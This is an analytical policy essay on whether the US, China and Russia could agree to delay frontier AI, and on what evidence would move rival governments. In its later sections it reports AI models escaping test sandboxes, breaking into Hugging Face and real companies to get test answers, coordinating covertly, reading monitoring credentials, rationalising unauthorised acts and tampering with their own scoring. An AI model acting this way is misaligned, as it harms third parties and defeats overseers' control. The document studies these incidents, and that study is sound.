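Russia should still be part of any agreement to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would be worth much less without Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. The three governments could add this to their planned nuclear talks and leave limits on AI training to the United States and China, which do most of the training.

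### Russia as an outsider without chips

The United States and China could instead leave Russia out and refuse to sell it AI chips. They could do this quickly, since American export controls already prohibit such sales from the United States, and neither country would have to trust Putin. The ban would become more effective for a while as Russia's existing chips wore out.

The other half would be up to China. Huawei makes AI chips that American law can't easily keep from Russia, and the two countries share a border more than 4,000 kilometers long. Beijing would have to treat Russia as a danger soon after promising the opposite. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n policy at summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders signed a declaration in May 2026 that plans cooperation on subjects ranging from AI to the protection of rare tigers. China has so few good chips of its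 own that it might not mind losing the Russian sales, but it would mind the damage to the relationship.

Excluding Russia would also give it good reason to welcome smugglers and defectors, and no reason to admit inspectors. American and Chinese intelligence agencies could look for large data centers by their power use, but would find it much harder to tell what a small one was doing. That risk seems acceptable for a delay of a year or two, but during a longer delay the same small data center would become more dangerous every year.

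### Russia as a later member

Both MIRI's draft and Plan A would bring Russia in only after the United States and China had started. Those two could settle the difficult terms between themselves, deny Russia chips in the meantime, and then offer it a supply of monitored chips if it joined. Plan A would also offer it AI models and a share of the wealth from them. Russia can neither make frontier chips nor reliably buy them, so this is a generous offer, and it might be worth more to Russia than a small chance of winning a race alone.

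Putin could refuse to join an agreement founded by the United States and China for the reason he gave at AI Journey. Foreigners who monitored Russia's chips might switch them off, and inspectors would apply requirements that Russia hadn't written. The two founders could reduce the first worry by promising not to disable chips that stayed within the rules, and by giving Russia some of the inspectors' jobs, including in American and Chinese data centers. But Russia would still be joining late, under rules that others had written, and it cares about that more than most countries do.

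Russia could also use the months before it joined to buy chips, download models and demand more in return for joining. The United States and China would do better to offer Russia terms on the day they signed, and to set a date after which those terms would become less generous.

This design seems the best of the three for any delay longer than about two years, because it lets the countries at the frontier start without Russia's consent and still gives Russia a reason to join before it becomes dangerous. But it works only if China applies the pressure, because the United States has already used most of its economic leverage on Russia. China buys Russian oil and supplies much of Russia's electronics, so Putin could not easily ignore a demand from Xi. China has never publicly threatened to restrict that trade over AI, and it would have little reason to do so unless it feared an uncontrolled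 Russian model more than it valued Russia as a partner against the United States.

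## What evidence must do to move rival governments

Washington and Beijing would agree to a delay only if each saw enough danger in AI to prefer stopping together to racing, and believed that the other did too. Distrust makes this hard. Each has reason to doubt the other's warnings, because the United States restricts China's supply of chips and China is trying to catch up.

The best hope is probably a laboratory result that scientists in both countries can reproduce on their own models, together with a warning shot, meaning an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but limited enough to recover from. Politicians could dismiss the laboratory result as artificial if nothing had happened outside the laboratory, and the incident as a fluke if nobody could reproduce it.

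### Five tests

Evidence of danger is more likely to lead to a joint delay if it passes five tests:

1. It shows harm to both countries.
2. The rival can check it without trusting the source.
3. Each government knows that the other has seen it.
4. It shows what to stop.
5. It comes in time.

The harm has to reach both countries, because a government that expects only its rival to suffer has little reason to give anything up. For example, proof that a model can shut down power grids might frighten a rival but please the country that owns the model.

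Rival governments need to be able to check evidence of a danger, because either side could exaggerate it to slow the other down. Tsinghua University's security research center, CISS, describes how China's national vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba then banned Claude internally, while American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Either warning could be accurate, but each also helps the home country's companies. Evidence of nuclear tests was easier to trust because any country could sample fallout that drifted across its border.

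Suppose American and Chinese scientists each find that nobody can control the next generation of models, and both governments keep the result secret. Each government wants a joint delay but expects the other to race, so both race. A shared briefing could prevent this if the right people attended. At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Sheehan thinks officials in a serious exchange can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, even if they don't trust its promises.

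Evidence also has to point to something governments can stop. A general finding that AI is dangerous could justify a limit on training runs, a ban on automated AI research or just a rule against publishing weights. The evidence must also arrive early enough for governments to negotiate. Even conclusive evidence would come too late if talks took two years and a dangerous system was one year away.

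### How five kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | Harm to both? | Can the rival check it? | Does each know the other has seen it? | Does it show what to stop? | Does it come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and expert opinion | Yes, if the argument is right | The reasoning, but not the conclusion | Yes, if public | Only roughly | Yes |
| Laboratory tests | Yes, if the behavior would occur outside the laboratory | Yes for open models, with difficulty for closed ones | Yes, if published or run jointly | Often | Probably |
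| Quantified risk estimates | Yes | Hardly | Yes, if public | No | Yes |
| A warning shot | Yes, if either country could be next | Partly, from the victims' records | Usually | Sometimes | Perhaps |
| A disaster | Yes, if both suffer | The damage, but perhaps not the cause | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps not |

Theoretical arguments about AI risk have already had some influence in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng warning in 2024 that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, warns that AI might one day copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with humanity for control. The United States and China were also among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which, as Roussel and colleagues note, raised concerns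 about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. But none of these documents required anyone to stop anything, so the governments gave up little by accepting them.

In April 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, two former US national security officials and a China researcher, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing making the case that people could lose control of AI. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). That is encouraging, but they were judging their own trip, and they don't report that any Chinese official changed position.

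Laboratory tests are better evidence because a rival can repeat them. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 large language models across seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of them and signs that several would engage in strategic deception, much as American developers had found in their own tests. Beijing can believe the Shanghai results without having to trust an American company such as Anthropic. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of such models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, but now take it more seriously. If Lu is right, a failure in a Chinese model would persuade Beijing more than a worse failure in an American one.

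The most alarming results will probably come from the strongest models, which American companies keep closed. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test a closed model without revealing it or the tests, using a secure chip that runs only test code both governments have approved. Inspectors would have to make sure that they had the real model, that neither side could steal anything and that the tests measured what mattered. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined state, and they consider the science of testing immature. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that if an American project stops training because of an imminent catastrophe, Washington should tell China and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that prompted the decision. Sharing such evidence would be much easier if the two countries had already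 practiced on a less alarming model.

A government needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is before it can tell whether the risk is high enough to make delay its best response when its rivals delay. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. But nobody can check such a number against a record of past extinctions, and an official who dislikes it can easily find an expert who gives a lower one.

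A warning shot gives officials an actual event to consider. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, calls OpenAI's July hacking incident "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like. She thinks that honestly showing China such evidence is a powerful way to influence it. The victim's computers also hold records of the incident that the developer can't alter. But people can draw different lessons from the same incident. An engineer might conclude that the company should build a better test environment, while a supporter of MIRI's treaty might conclude that it should stop training.

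An AI disaster would make the danger impossible to ignore, but governments might still disagree about its cause. Covid-19 killed millions of people and hurt every major economy, yet the United States and China blamed each other and still dispute where the virus came from. The disaster might also destroy the computer records investigators would need, or leave nobody able to stop the system responsible.

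### Proof of danger and proof of power

Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, so it can make a race worse. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the potential for cyberattacks with Anthropic's Mythos model drove the White House to start licensing frontier models. But Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese company Zhipu, responded to the same model in June by telling Elon Musk that China would match it before the end of the year.

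Chinese officials also had mixed reactions. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that they worried Mythos could be used as a weapon against China and also asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use it. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition. These are only a few reactions, and Tang had a product to promote, but governments usually want a new weapon when they see that a rival has it.

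In the worked example of the two racing countries, a government keeps an agreement only if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the benefit of winning. Suppose a frightening demonstration raises its estimate of the harm from 90 to 135, but also raises its estimate of the benefit from 100 to 150. The government still prefers to cheat, even though it is more afraid.

The most useful evidence would show that the developer can't control the system. Other armies have less reason to want a model that attacks targets its operator has forbidden than one that attacks only the targets its operator chooses. Even this evidence may not be enough, because each government could believe that its own engineers would fix the fault first. Evidence that the best engineers in each country had tried to fix it and failed would be harder to dismiss.

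### The ozone hole

Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before scientists were certain of the harm it addressed, although the treaty is often cited as proof that governments will act once scientists are certain. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had argued in 1974 that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.

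In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. NASA scientists then confirmed the drop when they found the same low values in satellite data that their software had flagged as possible errors. In 1986 scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs, solar activity or changing winds had caused the ozone hole.

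Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Research aircraft were still studying the Antarctic ozone hole that month, and their measurements, which tied the ozone loss to chlorine from CFCs, became public two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their talks because it was still unexplained. They relied mainly on models of future ozone loss and estimates of the harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency had projected more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer among Americans alive then or born by 2075. In 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out.

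The case passes all five tests. Ultraviolet light would harm people in every country, several governments could measure ozone themselves, scientists from many countries had assessed the evidence together, the chemicals responsible had been identified, and the damage was slow enough to limit. The case also shows that governments can agree to a moderate limit while the evidence is incomplete and tighten it later, which is probably the most useful lesson for AI.

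The Montreal Protocol didn't require any country to give up military power. Proof that CFCs destroyed ozone didn't make countries want more of them, whereas evidence that AI is dangerously powerful might make governments want it more. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market, and a country that cheated would have gained only cheaper refrigeration. Nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that offers most of the same advantages. Even without a military race, China joined the protocol only in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change.

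### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s scientists showed American and Soviet leaders a danger to both countries. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in 1983 that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block the sun and cool the middle of the continents to between −15 and −25°C. People in the attacking country would have starved even if the enemy had never fired back.

The Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov reached a similar conclusion that year with their own climate simulation. Scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed the results publicly over a satellite link, in an attempt to make sure each side knew the other had seen the evidence. But the Soviet check was less independent than it looked, because Aleksandrov had adapted an American climate model.

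The research was much less clear about what to do. Sagan wanted arsenals small enough that using all of them couldn't cause a nuclear winter. But the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of a nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defense. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated that the cooling would be much milder, which gave skeptics a reason to ignore the subject. More recent models again project severe cooling, and scientists still argue about how much smoke would rise high enough to cause it.

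Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to Soviet action on nuclear arms. His statement is the best evidence that the research mattered, but he made it more than a decade after the events, and the Soviet Union also had urgent economic reasons to cut its arsenal. The 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow that eliminated a whole class of missiles doesn't mention climate.

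Scientists can study a permanent loss of control over AI, like nuclear winter, only through models and small experiments. If they overstate an early result, a later correction could discredit the whole subject even if the corrected danger is still grave. An important difference is that a government could keep its nuclear weapons and avoid nuclear winter by not using them, whereas loss of control over AI could begin during development, before any leader had decided to use the system.

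### The pause on bird flu research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught natural H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They waited a year instead, while governments wrote safety rules.

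This is the closest of the three cases to a research pause. The scientists knew exactly which experiments to stop, and they acted on laboratory results before anyone had died. Specialists at American, Chinese and Russian institutions signed their statement and so accepted the same restraint.

The researchers also could not fully describe the danger without revealing part of how to make the virus. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in full by June. AI developers would have the same problem if they gave a rival enough detail to reproduce a dangerous ability, so a secure test would be better than a detailed report.

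The pause was much easier than a pause in frontier AI would be. A small group of scientists who mostly knew one another controlled the experiments, and none of them expected a year's delay to lose their country a war or their employer billions of dollars. They could also promise to restart soon. No foreign inspectors checked their laboratories, and hardly anyone thought inspections were necessary, because the scientists had so little to gain by cheating.

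### Surveys and war games

No one seems to have published an experiment that gives officials in the United States, China or Russia evidence about AI and measures whether they become more willing to accept a joint delay. Most studies measure what people already believe. In American polls cited by Roussel and colleagues, 61 percent said AI posed risks to humanity and about 60 percent supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

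*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, their support for regulation that slows AI and for a global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people's countries should help to solve global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. A treaty would need that kind of support, but neither set of questions shows whether a warning shot would increase it.

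The Chinese public appears less worried. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was richer and more urban than the country as a whole. Wang (2026) attributes the quiet Chinese debate about AI to "control, not consent", so officials may know less about public opinion than they think. In any case, Xi could sign a treaty without much public support.

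The views of Chinese specialists are more relevant. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking small groups of influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. The groups ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Sheehan says they were more like focus groups than surveys, so the change might partly reflect who took part. If the change is real, it shows that a well-connected group can change its mind within two years. But Beijing can address job losses without American help.

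*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a survey of American and Chinese AI experts on which risks are real and how to address them. The paper predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, though perhaps some unexpected agreement between the two countries. The survey would be inexpensive and worth doing, and it should include Russian experts, since hardly any comparable evidence about their views exists.

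In the best direct study of persuasion about AI risk, which didn't involve governments, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people debate the risks to humanity for months in 2022. About half were forecasters with excellent records, and half were specialists. The AI specialists finished with a median estimate of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the forecasters with 0.38 percent. Hardly anyone had changed their mind, although there were prizes for persuasive arguments. In a later project, 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks on the same disagreement and barely narrowed it. Diplomats are unlikely to do better at persuading one another by argument, because they also have national interests to defend.

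War games test something closer to an official's job. RAND has run the largest series, with 52 sessions of nine AI crises by October 2025, according to Girven. Players act as the senior officials who advise the US president. Each two-hour session has two turns, and the crisis changes between them.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these games, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and that the United States should then prepare to preempt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought the two responses were incompatible. In the second turn, a week later, they learned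 that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

RAND played this game four times in 2025 with 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. Fifty people are too few to predict what an American government would do. But the finding that the players' response depended above all on who was to blame is convincing, because it appeared in all four sessions and makes sense. The game was easier than a real crisis, since players received a confirmed answer after one week. A warning shot with a disputed cause could push the two countries toward war instead of a delay.

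*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a different crisis. Players learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to build human-level AI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have built it already. Players who worried most about safety favored actions that could give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up the United States or slow down China. The same news led the two groups to favor opposite policies, as the double effect would predict, though the game didn't measure what each player believed beforehand.

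Other games have been larger but less relevant. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, with 119 players, about a pandemic from an AI-designed virus. In the script, the pandemic led several states and other groups to race to acquire similar weapons. The players argued over whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three games, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

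None of these games had Chinese officials playing China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 game in which members of two congressional committees played against an AI agent playing China. The designers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, so lawmakers could learn about cyberattacks from the game but not whether Xi would believe an American warning. A joint game would be more informative. Organizers could give American and Chinese officials the same report of a dangerous test, tell some that it came from their own laboratory and others that it came from the rival's, and see how much the source mattered.

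### What counts as a genuine threat

Even convincing evidence won't trigger a delay if the two governments disagree about what it shows. In the post that introduced the phrase "genuine security threat", CCTV also insisted, according to Bloomberg, that all participating countries define the term together, and accused Washington of turning its own safety boundaries into rules for the world.

The post's main example of a model gone wrong was Claude, which it accused of covertly monitoring users. Bessent was concerned about powerful models reaching non-state actors. Each government can thus describe its rival's products as the threat and its own as competition. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition and expanding it later. Some Chinese scholars also want to limit the term. One, in an essay summarized by AI Safety in China, would include cyberattacks, loss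 of control and threats to critical infrastructure, but warns against using "AI security" to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

The two sides don't mean the same thing by "loss of control," which would otherwise be an obvious place to start. Zilan Qian found that Chinese definitions vary widely, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) says that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. The glossary proposes that people have lost control when a system fails to pursue the goals they intended or when they can't effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition is extremely broad and covers any chatbot that fails to pursue an intended goal by giving a customer the wrong refund.

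The Chinese government's safety framework also applies the term to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training takes in such knowledge. And Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. These meanings would lead to very different agreements:

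| What has gone out of control | Example | What a government would naturally restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A system's behavior, in any way | A chatbot issues the wrong refunds | The faulty product |
| Weapons knowledge | A terrorist learns from a model how to make a pathogen | Training data and the release of weights |
| Political information | A model writes text that the censors forbid | The model's answers |
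| People's ability to oversee and stop the system | A model copies itself and resists shutdown | Training of more capable models |

To agree on a delay, the two countries could adopt the last meaning, which is half of the Tsinghua definition, and add a test. For example, they might count the threat as genuine if a model continued a forbidden task after its operators tried to stop it, and if scientists from both countries could reproduce the failure.

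American and Chinese experts have already done some of the preparatory work. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a joint glossary of AI terms in national security, first published in 2024 and updated in January 2026. The glossary lists separate American and Chinese definitions side by side. This helps interpreters, but governments would need a single definition of any term they used in a trigger for stopping research.

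It isn't clear that Beijing would want this agreement. Arcesati says that Xi's July speech contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment as Western researchers understand it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* draws on conversations around the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. It says that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain support because Chinese regulators focus on information security and censorship.

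Asia Society sees more promise in cooperation against people who would misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Such an agreement may well be easier to reach, but it would restrict who could use powerful models without limiting how fast companies built stronger ones.

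## The evidence so far and how governments reacted

The strongest evidence of danger that a rival government could check for itself comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They did this during a test, without being told to. A more worrying finding came in November, when METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind the estimate before METR published it.

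No government appears to have limited frontier research because of either one. The US government took its toughest step in June, before both, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran them on computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got onto the internet anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

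The copies gained nothing from the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of those involved had already found the right answers by cheating, but thought the grading program would also check their method, which OpenAI's version didn't do. OpenAI had intended many of these copies to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages, share discoveries and divide up the work. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but put the goal first.

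The damage was limited. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool it used to watch for attacks. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

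OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. One of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and after an alarm on June 27 the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. By then Hugging Face had caught the intruders, reported them to the police and announced the attack. This makes the evidence much stronger, because OpenAI could hardly have staged the incident to advertise its models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, to defend itself, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

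OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, they did. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

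The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest kept attacking, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later view is more convincing, because bad instructions can explain why a model attacked a real company by mistake, but not why it continued after recognizing it.

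Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a British test. The institute is a government body with nothing to sell, so its report should be more persuasive abroad than a company's, although Beijing may not see Britain, a close American ally, as neutral.

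Anthropic then linked these incidents to a cause in an experiment. It trained a model on 80 practice tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked third parties, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's regular models did nothing as severe in the simulated cyberattacks.

A Chinese company with a strong model could repeat this experiment. Together, the experiment and the break-in at Hugging Face come close to the combination of laboratory result and incident most likely to persuade a rival. But the experiment also suggests an alternative to a delay. If cheating during training causes much of the trouble, companies could fix the practice tasks and continue their research. Anthropic warns that cheating is not the only cause.

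### What the companies stopped

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 18. Another reason for caution was early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

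Anthropic stopped its cyberattack tests on July 23 and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

These pauses show that a frontier company can halt part of its training within days if it wants to. They would do less to convince Beijing that American companies can restrain themselves, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no outside inspector confirmed that it had stopped.

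### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did over the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. So Anthropic has very probably sped up, but it may not have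 doubled its pace, and the share due to AI is much less certain.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold. Four days later, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, argued that it already had. Anthropic agreed in an amended filing on November 10. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models, and a foreign government can't test expectations about models that don't exist yet.

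This evidence is a better guide to what to stop than the break-ins are, because it points to automated AI research. But it could also make Beijing want to race. Suppose American companies progressed at twice the old pace for a year while Chinese companies did not speed up. An American lead worth six months of progress at the old pace would grow to 18 months. A Chinese official who expected this might decide to automate research faster instead of proposing to limit it.

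There may also be little time to negotiate. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Both could be right that AI research is accelerating but wrong about the timing, since one doubling doesn't show that another will follow.

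### Evidence of less danger

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the laboratory attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

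But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Something may have changed since the October report, or he may have used the term loosely for any AI that helps to build its successor. The October report deserves more weight because it gave figures, although they were the company's own. An official in either country who didn't want a delay could reasonably cite it against METR.

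The best evidence against the risk that AI will help novices misuse biology comes from a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A laboratory trial is a better test than a written exam because people can know how to do an experiment and still fail to carry it out.

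The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, however, and newer ones are much more capable. A trial of 153 people could also miss a modest benefit, and trained biologists might gain more than novices. The trial didn't test whether people could lose control of AI. But its results are a good reason to be careful about treating high scores on written biology tests as proof that anyone can make a weapon.

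### Warnings from staff

The staff letter on pacing came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they were worried about how the technology was advancing but didn't want a pause (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Some people inside the companies have gone further. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also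 quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

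The resignations deserve to be taken seriously because a person who leaves a well-paid job has less reason to exaggerate than a company with a product to sell. But Chinese officials can't examine the models that worried these employees, and they can point out that the employees who stayed disagree with one another about what to do.

### How Washington reacted

On June 2, President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order ruled out mandatory licenses. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Mythos and Fable off the market until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

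Anthropic's models were already back on the market when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The White House had worried mainly about misuse, which is a better reason to restrict who gets a model than to stop companies from building a stronger one. The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models, as the Center for American Progress points out, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than those Chinese models.

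After July, most of the pressure came from investigators. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states told the company to preserve its documents. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It could punish a company that misled its customers about safety, but that would not set a limit on how fast companies build new models.

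American voters seem to want more than this. In a poll published on October 8, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

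Such numbers could help a president who wanted to sign an agreement, though people who think AI is moving too fast may still oppose a treaty with China. Xi would probably feel less public pressure, since the Chinese public appears less worried.

### How Beijing reacted

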